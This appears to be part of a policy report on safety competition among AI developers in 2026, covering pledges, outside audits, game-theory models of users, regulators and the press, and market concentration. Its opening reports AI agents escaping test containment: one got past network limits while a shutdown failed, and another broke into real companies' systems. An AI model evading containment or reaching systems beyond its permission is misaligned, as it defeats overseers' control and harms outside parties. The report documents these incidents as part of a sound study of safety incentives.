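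The August measures weren't enough. On 20 September an agent in an offline training exercise got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. An automatic shutdown failed to trigger, and staff stopped the run two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. It paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. When it resumed in October, it barred frontier models from the internet during training, a rule that Mint's *Why OpenAI Is Blocking Its AI From Accessing The Internet* describes as temporary. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported that by November OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an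 order.

A developer that cared only about speed would have fixed the gap while the other runs continued. Still, both pauses were short and affected future models more than the products OpenAI was already selling. The September failure also shows why good intentions aren't enough for hidden safety work, since OpenAI had just spent heavily on containment and still didn't know about the hole in it.

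Other developers had similar trouble. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* recounts how Claude left a supposedly sealed environment during a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of three real companies. Anthropic later hardened its test environments and suspended many tests that gave models internet access, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Meta also disclosed an incident. Three rivals had thus made the same kind of mistake within months, and one plausible cause is a shared pressure to move fast. Another is that all three had trained models that were much better at hacking without realizing how far their test environments had fallen behind.

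### How Anthropic spends its lead

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. In the meantime it offered them to selected partners for defence against cyberattacks. Amodei writes in his October reply that the delay probably used up a significant part of the company's several-month lead. Anthropic acted like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which can be cautious because it is ahead.

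In November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. If six weeks is a large part of a company's lead, the company can't often delay training on its own without losing that lead.

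In a prisoner's dilemma, a player that would like to be careful should ask for rules that bind everyone. That is also Amodei's argument for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his proposals include independent tests, government power to block unsafe models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build its successor. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had already supported his call in September, although the American and Chinese governments rejected it.

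Self-interest could also have led Amodei to call for a slower pace. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he first did so. Slowing the race could protect Anthropic's lead, and a reputation for caution may appeal to investors. The estimate of the cost of delaying Mythos also comes from Amodei himself. Self-interest explains the biological filters less well, since they annoy customers and help competitors, unless Anthropic expects that an attack using its model would ruin the company.

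Anthropic's 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy suggests the opposite. The policy sets out what precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. According to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the third version dropped the commitment to slow down or stop on its own if Anthropic couldn't provide enough assurance about the risks. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks everyone should have to do. Under the new version, Anthropic also considers both the risk a model adds to existing risk and the total risk it poses.

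The comparison makes the policy depend partly on what competitors do. If rivals sell equally dangerous models, withholding one more may prevent little harm, and every developer can reason the same way. This is the clearest evidence in Anthropic's record for a race to the bottom, and it resembles the strategy of staying careful only while the other side does. Amodei defends the revision as necessary for flexibility, which is fair if the old commitments relied on measurements that nobody could make reliably. But Mowshowitz replies that if Anthropic says what precautions the whole industry needs, it should at least try hard to take them itself.

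### Outside reviewers and a shared promise

Review by outsiders is the practice that has spread best. In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on the risk of sabotage by its models, with a review by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. By February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to take part in a METR study of the agents they used internally, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026). In September 2026 Amodei promised METR or a similar group ongoing access like an employee's, and OpenAI soon announced that it would also give evaluators access.

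This pattern is what we would expect from a race to the top, and the imitation took days or months rather than the 17 months Meta took. The developers may also have expected governments to require outside evaluation soon, in which case they gave up little by volunteering early. OpenAI made its promise after its agents had attacked another company, so it had reason to repair its reputation as well as to match a rival.

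The reviews do change what developers publish. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, then issued an updated review describing changes that it expected the public report to include. In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", ITmedia (2026) reports. A company interested only in advertising would probably not volunteer a worse rating, although candour can also make later reassurances more convincing.

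In October, METR published a review of the August report's section on misalignment. METR agreed that the risk was low but criticized how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. It attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That counts against treating the low rating as a success for competition on safety. Competition is steadily removing those limits on capability, and a customer who sees only the word "low" can't tell which of these reasons explains the rating.

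On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Developers that signed promised to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and create ways to interrupt them, according to ABC Color (2026). Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that took part. According to Al Bayan, the signing countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The United States isn't on that list, though its treasury secretary joined the talks.

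Companies caught in a dilemma would want a joint promise like this, because no company would then lose its position by being careful alone. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's statement specifies neither a timetable nor sanctions, so companies that wanted only good publicity would sign the promise too. In Han and colleagues' model, inspection deters careless developers because those caught lose a round's earnings. Under the Call, independent experts may find out that a signatory has cut corners, but only its customers, its staff or a government acting under some other law could penalize it.

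## How checking by users, regulators and the press changes developers' choices

Customers can penalize a careless developer by leaving, and a short calculation shows how many of them would have to.

### How many users have to check

The following derivation is this report's own. A developer earns p per period from its users and saves c per period by skipping safety work. Income in the next period counts for δ times as much as income now, because some users leave regardless of safety and later money is worth less. A fraction q of users check the product and leave after one period if it is unsafe, while the others never notice.

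A developer that always does the safety work earns p − c in every period, worth (p − c) ÷ (1 − δ) in total. One that always skips it earns p in the first period and (1 − q)p in each later one, worth p + δ(1 − q)p ÷ (1 − δ). After multiplying both totals by 1 − δ, doing the work pays at least as well when p − c ≥ p − qδp, which simplifies to

c ≤ qδp.

If a regulator also imposes an expected fine of F per period on unsafe developers, the condition relaxes to

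c ≤ qδp + F.

With p = 10, δ = 0.9 and c = 3, a third of users must check. A fine of 1 lowers that share to two ninths, and a fine of 3 makes users' checks unnecessary.

A third of all customers is about three times the share of enterprise teams that changed their model provider in the past year for any reason (11%, as reported in the section on platforms). If only 11% would leave over a safety problem, developers would do safety work only if it cost less than about 10% of revenue. The true share could be higher, since most teams may have had no cause to leave. It could also be much lower for flattery, which many users like, and for harms to strangers.

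However, q counts all the users who leave, including those who did no checking themselves. One tester who publishes a result can lead thousands of customers to leave, so q depends largely on who has a reason to test and publish.

### Why checking fades when it works

Suppose checking a product lowers a user's payoff by 1 but spares her a loss of 20 if the product is unsafe. Checking is worthwhile only if more than one product in twenty is unsafe. Once developers do the safety work, users gain nothing by checking and gradually stop. When fewer than a third still check, developers can profitably skip the safety work again, and unsafe products return until checking is worthwhile.

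Users and developers are in balance when a third of users check and 5% of products are unsafe. Halving the cost of a check would lower the unsafe share to 2.5%, but a third of users would still check. A fine of 1 would instead reduce the share of users who check from a third to two ninths and leave the unsafe share at 5%.

This pattern appears in game theory's inspection game, in which a citizen chooses whether to commit a crime and an inspector chooses whether to spend resources checking. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives the standard result that each side's behaviour in equilibrium depends only on the other side's payoffs. If the citizen gains 1 from a crime and the penalty is 4, the inspector checks a quarter of the time. Doubling the penalty halves the inspection rate and leaves the crime rate unchanged.

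People don't behave exactly as the equilibrium predicts. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reviews laboratory experiments in which higher penalties reduced inspection, as predicted, but also deterred offenders more than predicted. Higher fines therefore probably reduce offending somewhat, even when they aren't large enough to prevent it on their own.

### Regulators need a reason to regulate

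Offenders are fined only if somebody catches them, and regulators too can save money by not checking. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models three populations whose members copy their most successful peers. Users adopt an AI system or refuse it, developers make it safe or unsafe, and regulators enforce the rules or don't. The table gives the payoffs when users adopt the system and enforcement is cheap.

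| Developer's product | Regulator | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Doesn't enforce | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Doesn't enforce | 4 | 4 |

The regulator's funding comes from users adopting AI, so its payoff is 4 if it does nothing and lower if it enforces the rules. Enforcement therefore disappears, however severe the punishment, and developers stop making safe products. Users then adopt AI only if an unsafe system is better for them than none.

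Alalawi and colleagues test two remedies. In one, the government rewards regulators who catch an unsafe developer. In the simulations with large populations, the reward exceeds the cost of punishing by 1.5 and enforcement costs 0.5, so if all users adopt AI, regulators gain by enforcing as long as more than a third of developers are unsafe. Developers comply as long as more than a third of regulators enforce. But as developers comply, regulators catch fewer offenders and earn fewer rewards, so they stop enforcing and unsafe products return. This cycle occurs when unsafe AI does users little or moderate harm and half of each population starts out cooperative. Users never adopt AI when the harm is as large as the benefit of safe AI, or when it is moderate and few in each population start out cooperative.

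The other solution is conditional trust, in which users know each regulator's reputation and adopt AI only if its regulator enforces the rules. A lax regulator then gets a payoff of 0 instead of 4, while a diligent one gets 3.5 when developers obey the rules, so it keeps enforcing even when there are no violations to catch. This breaks the cycle and can lead to safe, widely adopted AI, whether or not unsafe AI is worse for users than no AI.

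Conditional trust fails as a remedy when enforcement costs the regulator 5 instead of 0.5. This follows almost directly from the payoffs, since a regulator won't spend 5 to protect an income of 4 unless rewards for catching offenders make up the difference. Conditional trust can then reduce adoption, because users turn down slightly risky systems that would still have benefited them. Even when enforcement costs only 0.5, more than one user in eight must be willing to adopt at the start, or a regulator overseeing only safe developers can't recover its cost.

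Alalawi and colleagues think evaluating frontier AI is plausibly expensive, because evaluators need the same computing power and experts that developers compete for. They recommend that governments build their own capacity to test models and subsidize good evaluators. They also want a public register of models, so that users can tell which evaluation belongs to which system.

### Users who pay to check

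Conditional trust assumes that users learn a regulator's reputation without effort. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) assume instead that checking lowers the user's payoff, which can represent the effort of testing a model's answers or of finding out how auditors judged it. They define trust as checking less often. In their model, a user and a developer interact for ten rounds, and the developer's product is either safe or unsafe for all ten.

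Some users always adopt, some never do, and others reciprocate, meaning they adopt in the first round, check the product every round, and stop using it if it proves unsafe. Here are the average payoffs per round, where k is the cost of a check and an unsafe developer pays a small fine of 0.1 for each round of use.

| User | User's payoff, safe product | User's payoff, unsafe product | Developer's payoff, safe | Developer's payoff, unsafe |
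|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopts | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Never adopts | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Reciprocates | 4 − k | −0.08 − k | 3.5 | 0.39 |

An unsafe developer loses nine tenths of its income from each user who reciprocates. If all other users always adopt, safety becomes more profitable once about 11% of users reciprocate, and the formula c ≤ qδp + F gives almost the same figure. The share is below a third because safety work costs only an eighth of revenue here.

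Whether even 11% will keep checking depends on k. At k = 0.1, reciprocating is better for a user than always adopting if more than about 14% of products are unsafe. At k = 0.5, that threshold rises to about 69%. Above k = 0.72, reciprocating is worse than always adopting no matter how many products are unsafe.

Two more types of user check less often. One checks only a quarter of the time after seeing three safe rounds in a row, and the other does the same after three unsafe rounds, once it has given up on the product. Each needs fewer than five checks in ten rounds if the developer keeps behaving as the user expects. In a simulation with all five types, developers quickly became safe when checking reduced a user's payoff only slightly. When the reduction, k, was 0.5, an eighth of what a safe product is worth to the user, safety rose and collapsed in cycles. At k = 1, most users at first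 adopted without checking, then developers exploited them, and finally users abandoned the product.

Bashir and colleagues also work out which market states are stable, meaning that they can last once reached. A market where everyone adopts safe products is stable if the fine exceeds the cost of safety. If the fine is smaller, a market where everyone adopts unsafe products is stable as long as those products are better than nothing. If unsafe products are worse than nothing, a market with unsafe products and no users is stable whatever the fine, so a good law could arrive too late to win users back.

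By that analysis, the success with cheap checking doesn't last, because the simulated fine was only a fifth of the cost of safety. Once all products are safe, users who never check save the cost of checking, k, so their share slowly grows. A fine larger than the cost of safety would solve this, but in the model every unsafe developer whose product is used pays the fine automatically. Real regulators have to find the offenders, which brings back the problem Alalawi and colleagues describe.

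Developers are more likely to stay safe when users experiment. In another version, users and developers learned by trial and error instead of copying each other. With 1% of choices made at random, developers stayed mostly safe at k = 1 but became unsafe by k = 2, which is half the value of the product. With 10% random choices, 56% of developers were still safe at k = 2. A market may therefore benefit from a few people who keep testing products out of curiosity or stubbornness, even when the tests aren't worth their time.

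### When journalists do the checking

Newspapers can spread the cost of one investigation over many readers. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, by Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, describes three companies that made changes after bad publicity. In 2024, Google's AI search feature suggested putting glue on pizza, and Google improved it after the story spread. Apple apologized and changed its rules after the Guardian reported that contractors were listening to Siri recordings. After a Vox investigation, OpenAI dropped contract clauses that barred departing staff from criticizing it.

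The model has no regulator. Each user either always adopts, never adopts, follows a free source that guesses at random, or pays for a source that is right 90% of the time. A user gains 0.4 from adopting a safe product and loses 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one. The developer earns 0.4 from each adoption.

If every user follows a source that is right with probability a, a safe developer earns 0.4a minus its safety cost, and an unsafe one earns 0.4(1 − a). Safety pays when

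safety cost ≤ 0.4 × (2a − 1).

A source that is right 90% of the time has 80% of the effect of a perfect one, and a source that is right 75% of the time has half the effect. Random guessing has no effect, because it punishes safe developers as often as unsafe ones.

With a 90% accurate source, cooperation survived in the simulations if safety cost less than about 0.25 and the source cost less than about 0.35. The price limit makes sense because a user gains only 0.36 from following the source even if every product is safe. Within these limits, the behavior of users and developers usually cycled. Users who followed the accurate source rewarded safe developers, and other users then stopped paying for information and adopted every product. Unsafe developers then became more common, which made the accurate source valuable again.

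The outcome depended heavily on the starting state. In one setting, the cycle continued if half of developers were safe at the start, but if only 45% were, the system collapsed until developers made only unsafe products and nobody used them. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting states under their usual settings, and 38.6% ended in collapse. Smaller simulated populations could escape collapse when their members occasionally changed strategy at random, which again suggests that it helps to have a few participants who keep experimenting.

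The cited press cases are encouraging, but they involve easy changes. A company loses very little by removing a contract clause, so these cases don't show that bad publicity can make a developer delay a profitable model. Han and colleagues list the effect of scandals on developers' incentives as an open question. The media model also covers only harm to users themselves, so it leaves out readers who keep using an assistant after learning that it harms other people.

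### Who checks the commentators

Journalists, too, can save money by not investigating. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add them to the model of Alalawi and colleagues as a fourth population, which they call commentators. A commentator gains reputation from a correct recommendation and loses some from a wrong one. Investigating guarantees a correct answer, and it pays when

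cost of investigating < share of users who listen × chance that a lazy commentator is wrong × (reputation gained when right + reputation lost when wrong).

Suppose everyone listens to commentators, those who don't investigate are wrong half the time, and each of the two kinds of reputation is worth 1. Commentators will then investigate if doing so costs less than 1. If investigating cost 5, they would do it only if the two kinds of reputation were worth more than 10 in total.

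Commentators can investigate developers or regulators. If they investigate developers, users avoid unsafe products, so developers comply whenever the product is worth more to them than the safety work costs. Enforcement then adds nothing, and regulators stop enforcing. If commentators investigate regulators instead, safety requires the regulator's funding to exceed its costs and the fine to exceed the cost of safety. Investigating developers is therefore the more robust choice in the model, if commentators can find out what happens inside a company.

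Good journalism is probably less stable in reality than in the model. The model's lazy commentators are wrong half the time even when every developer is safe, which reveals that they haven't investigated. A real commentator could call every product safe without investigating and be right for as long as developers made safe products. The reward for investigating would then disappear once investigations had led developers to make safe products, as it does for users and regulators.

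### Language models in the same roles

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had language models play the user, the developer and the regulator, with the same payoffs that Alalawi and colleagues used. All three players were OpenAI's GPT-4o in some games and Mistral AI's Mistral Large in others. The players couldn't communicate.

In a one-round game where users could see regulators' reputations, theory predicted cooperation if enforcement was cheap but not if it was expensive. GPT-4o agents tended to cooperate in both cases, while Mistral Large agents did not tend to cooperate in either, and those playing users mostly refused to adopt the developers' products. Without information about reputations, GPT-4o agents playing users usually refused too, although theory mostly predicted that they would adopt unsafe products.

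Repeating a game normally encourages cooperation, but when GPT-4o played developers and regulators in ten-round games, both began cooperatively and became less so. Mistral Large's cooperation dipped and then recovered. The researchers also gave one player at a time a personality, such as a cautious user or a strict regulator. Most of these games ended with no adoption, no safety and no enforcement, although theory predicted all three under those conditions.

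Balabanova and colleagues ran one-round games with the same two models and added a commentator. As predicted, commentators investigated when the reputational reward was high enough, and when they investigated developers, the developers mostly complied and the regulators did nothing. But when commentators investigated regulators, the regulators still mostly failed to enforce, and developers complied less often.

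The two models behaved so differently that we can't learn much from them about how people would behave. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models' choices reflect both the payoffs and attitudes in their training text, such as distrust of regulators, but they didn't test this. Both models are also old. The experiments are more useful as a warning to anyone who wants AI agents to buy products or monitor suppliers. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), on marketplaces where language models are the sellers, points out that such a seller responds to the wording of its prompt and doesn't reliably choose the most profitable option. A penalty that would deter a rational seller may therefore have no effect on it.

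### Where cheap checking could come from

All these models support making checks easier, and Bashir and colleagues list audits, independent evaluations and reports by red teams (testers who try to make a model misbehave) as ways to do it. Three American states have passed laws that require some of this information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, who can often see a problem without investigating because they work next to it. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison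 Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

The fines alone won't change much. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. In the example with p = 10 and c = 3, if a period is a year, F is 0.02. That lowers the share of users who must check from 33.3% to 33.1%. The laws will have to work mainly by giving customers, journalists and other governments something to act on.

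Speed matters because a developer keeps the income it earns before anyone notices. If users who check discover a fault only after T periods, the condition for safety becomes

c ≤ qδᵀp.

In the same example, a delay of four periods raises the share of users who must check from a third to 46%. After a delay of twelve periods, safety work isn't worthwhile for the developer even if every user checks. Rules on incident reports shorten the part of the delay between when a developer finds a fault and when the public learns of it, but a developer can't report a fault it hasn't found.

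Audits can find such faults, though not reliably. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and recognizes a deficient one 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given deficiency is 0.8 × 8 ÷ 20 = 32% in one audit and 69% over three annual audits. The book recommends better detection and better-targeted inspections over more auditors. That may be cheaper, but perfect detection would raise the chance of a catch in one audit only from 32% to 40%, while inspecting all 20 controls would raise it to 80%. Annual audits also work better for checking a company's lasting practices than its models, because the company will replace some models before the auditor returns.

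Like the regulators in the models, an auditor who has found nothing for years is tempted to save money by looking less carefully. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites work by Bova and colleagues on how incentives for vigilance decline in markets for AI audits. Rewarding auditors only for the faults they find would recreate the cycle that Alalawi and colleagues found among regulators. It would be better to plant known faults and reward auditors for catching them, because auditors would then have a reason to work carefully even when the developer has done nothing wrong.

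Published information also has to reach people in a form they can use. Few customers will read a safety framework, but a large buyer could require a clean audit in its contract, and a newspaper could compare incident reports from several developers. METR already does something similar for specialists by reviewing Anthropic's risk reports.

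## Whether the market stays divided among many developers

Customers who learn that an assistant is unsafe can punish its developer only if they can switch to a competitor's. At the end of 2026 they can, but the number of real alternatives depends on how one measures the market.

### Who has the customers

Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) gives estimates from the traffic analyst Similarweb of how browser visits are divided among AI assistants. A Russian report, *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), gives figures from the marketing agency Graphite, which also used Similarweb's data but included mobile apps.

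| Assistant | Browser visits, September 2026 | Browser and app visits, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| Grok | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Copilot | 1.5% | not listed |
| Perplexity | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. For browser visits,

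56.4² + 25.0² + 9.6² + 3.4² + 2.3² + 1.5² + 0.9² ≈ 3,918,

which is roughly what two or three equal firms would score. In October 2025, when ChatGPT had 71.8%, the index was about 5,400. ChatGPT didn't lose visits in 2026, but Gemini and Claude grew much faster. The American merger guidelines of 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so this one still qualifies by a wide margin.

With apps included, the index is about 6,700, well above the 5,000 that two equal firms would score. It still captures little of the use of assistants built into other products. Copilot runs within Windows and Office, and Google shows AI-written answers in 62% of American searches, where people see them without choosing an assistant. The index also doesn't measure how easily a new firm could enter the market or whether the firms' models differ.

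Business customers are split more evenly between developers. *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that 44.8% of American firms using Ramp, a corporate card company, paid Anthropic in October 2026, up from 16.6% a year earlier. The share paying OpenAI was 40.6%, the same as before. Many firms pay both. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that in September 43.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 55.9% paid for any AI. At least 28.5% (43.8 + 40.6 − 55.9) must therefore have paid both, or about half of the firms that paid for AI. These firms can move work from one developer to the other in an afternoon.

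The largest customers matter most, since 1% of firms account for 80% of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. They can afford to test models carefully, but their needs may differ from those of a school or a small shop.

### What pushes towards a few firms

Training a frontier model costs far more than using it to answer one more question, as Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt note in *Safety vs. Performance* (2024). Suppose customers pay developers 60 billion dollars a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend 10 billion a year on training to stay competitive. The market can then support six equal firms. If training costs double and the 60 billion stays the same, it can support three.

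Recent figures suggest that fierce competition could end in concentration if a large developer runs out of money. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose only 1.65% in October. The average price of AI output fell 21%, so they bought about 29% more of it for nearly the same money. Lower prices help customers but leave developers less to spend on training. OpenAI's operating loss was about $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter, compared with $567 million at Anthropic, and OpenAI has had trouble raising even a reduced sum from investors.

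A newcomer also needs huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies make. It may have to rent them from a competitor, as Anthropic does from Google. Established developers also learn where a model fails from millions of user conversations, which helps them improve it and attract more users. But this feedback can teach a model to flatter users, as OpenAI found when it trained on thumbs-up clicks.

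Some companies can offer AI to people who already use their other products. Gemini's share of browser visits rose from 13.6% to 25.0% in eleven months, and Infobae considers distribution through Google's other products a decisive factor. Google also released a better model, Gemini 3, at the start of that period, so the figures don't separate the two causes. Gemini's growth made the market less concentrated because it took share from ChatGPT, the market leader. If Gemini overtook ChatGPT and kept growing, the market would become more concentrated.

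Finally, an assistant that remembers years of someone's projects and preferences is hard to leave. This reduces the share of users who would leave over a safety problem, which gives the developer less reason to do safety work. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reports that 45% of new users of Claude's website were still using it after six months, up from 25%. Retention may have risen because Claude improved or because leaving became harder, but more than half of new users still left.

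### What keeps the market divided

Open-weight models limit what developers can charge, because any hosting company can offer a good one for little more than the cost of running it. Common programming interfaces also make switching easier. Ramp finds that changing models is getting easier for companies and that buyers have the stronger position in contract negotiations. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from metered use, so many customers can leave by sending their next request elsewhere. Yet, as noted earlier, only 11% of enterprise teams changed providers in a year, probably because many firms keep their old provider and add a second.

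Specialization also leaves room for several developers, though platforms sometimes still converge on one model. A developer can even distinguish itself by its conduct. In February 2026 Anthropic advertised Claude as ad-free, just as ChatGPT began showing ads to free users. Weeks later Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Claude rose to the top of the American App Store. Claude's share of browser visits quadrupled between October 2025 and September 2026. Its models also improved over those months, so these gains are only suggestive evidence that users reward principles.

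Governments keep some developers in business for political reasons. Chinese companies have a large home market that OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve, and European governments want a European supplier. But political support doesn't create demand abroad. Fewer than 1% of American firms on Ramp pay the French developer Mistral AI, and demand is weak even among multinationals with European offices.

### How scrutiny of large firms helps small ones

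Jagadeesan and colleagues show that safety requirements can help small firms compete with incumbents, even though incumbents can best afford to meet them. This can happen when the public and regulators watch large firms more closely than small ones.

In their model, an incumbent and a newcomer each have a set of training examples. Each company chooses what fraction to label with the best-performing answer, labels the rest with the safest answer, and fits a linear regression to the result. A company suffers reputational damage if its model strays too far from the safe answers, and this limit is stricter for the incumbent. More data brings the incumbent closer to the best performance its limit allows, but never beyond it. A newcomer with a looser limit can therefore outperform the incumbent using a finite amount of data, even if the incumbent has infinite data.

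With settings based on real language models, the amount of data the newcomer needs first grows in proportion to the incumbent's dataset, then more slowly, and finally stops growing. In the middle range, when the incumbent's dataset grows tenfold, the newcomer needs only 5.6 times as much data as before. The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly as the two companies' safety limits converge. Halving the gap between the limits multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about 8, or by about 15 once the gap is small.

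The newcomer in this model wins because its product is less safe, which is a drawback of this route into the market. New York's RAISE Act creates a similar gap in safety requirements by covering only large developers. The result also covers only the data a newcomer needs, so it doesn't show that a newcomer could get chips or customers. And it weakens when safety and performance go together. For example, not deleting customers' files makes an agent both safer and more useful.

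### Many developers with similar models

Competition between AI providers protects a user from their biases and mistakes only if these differ from one provider to another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. When both were wrong, more accurate models agreed more often, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

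Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which raises agreement even among models that are not alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this with 38 newer models on ten benchmarks. Agreement was still about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. This figure leaves out some shared error, because they estimated chance from the other models' answers, so a mistake that every model makes partly counts as chance. Pairs whose writing differed most in its underlying patterns shared about half as many excess errors as the most similar pairs.

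Correlation sharply reduces what a user gains by consulting more models. If n models have equally large errors that correlate at r, their average is as accurate as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of different models correlated at 0.59. Thirty such estimates are worth only 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.77 between three older models' forecasting errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At 0.77, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.3 independent ones, whereas people at 0.2 would be worth five.

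The best models may be an exception. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares ten models on 62 tasks. Most deviated on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the deviations of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, correlated at only 0.12. A user who compares those two may therefore get a real second opinion. But all these studies measure mistakes, not developers' aims. Two companies' models can get different questions wrong even if both companies want users to buy a more expensive plan.

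Different companies' models have come to give more similar creative answers. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, asked 68 models from 12 companies for unusual uses of everyday objects. The average distance in meaning between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 for the earliest models, from 2023, to below 0.40 for the latest. The decline was much smaller on ordinary open-ended requests, from 0.34 to just above 0.32. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that newer models are closer to other companies' models.

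In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that a single score for meaning misses many other differences between models. They compared 18 models on 25 measures, including vocabulary, layout and how answers open and close. Between 2024 and 2026, models from different families became less alike on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. But most of the differences were in wording and presentation. In overall meaning, answers from two different models were almost as close as two answers from the same one, so switching models can give a user a fresh style but often won't provide a different idea.

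### Why the models resemble each other

Developers train on much of the same text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to shared web collections such as Common Crawl, and to similar designs, training objectives and fine-tuning methods. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested how much fine-tuning can change what a model has already learned from such text. They fine-tuned a model on about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When asked for metaphors about time, the model still chose a river in 48% of cases and did not learn the sandwich comparison. It did learn the comparison when the example was repeated five to seven times. Fine-tuning can therefore add variety, but developers have to overcome habits from the original training. The cause of these habits is only partly understood, because how often an image appears in the training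 text did not by itself predict which image a model would prefer.

Models also become more alike when developers copy each other. A developer can catch up cheaply by training its model on the answers of a rival's model (distillation), but it copies the rival model's mistakes along with its skills. Outsiders rarely know when this has happened. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, but knew of no public connection between the two.

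Models also become more alike when every company keeps whichever version scores best on the same benchmarks. Using one model to grade another adds to the problem, because the grader accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. A developer that trains on those grades rewards its model for sharing the grader's errors.

### When competition rewards being different

Similar models may still produce varied work if the people who use them compete with each other. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models this with a game like Scattergories, in which players name, say, a fish beginning with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer.

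In his simplest example, two producers use the same AI tool to make one of two products, worth 3 and 2. If both make the same product, they split its value. A producer without a competitor would always make the better product. With a competitor, each chooses it with probability p, and in equilibrium both products must be equally profitable:

3 × (1 − p ÷ 2) = 2 × (1 − (1 − p) ÷ 2), so p = 0.8.

The value of the products that reach the market is then 3.6 on average, compared with 3 if both always made the better one. For society, the best probability of making the better one would be 0.6, which gives 3.8. Raghavan proves that, in general, more competitors or a heavier penalty for duplication makes output more diverse, but still less diverse than would be best. Competition always produces at least half of the best achievable total.

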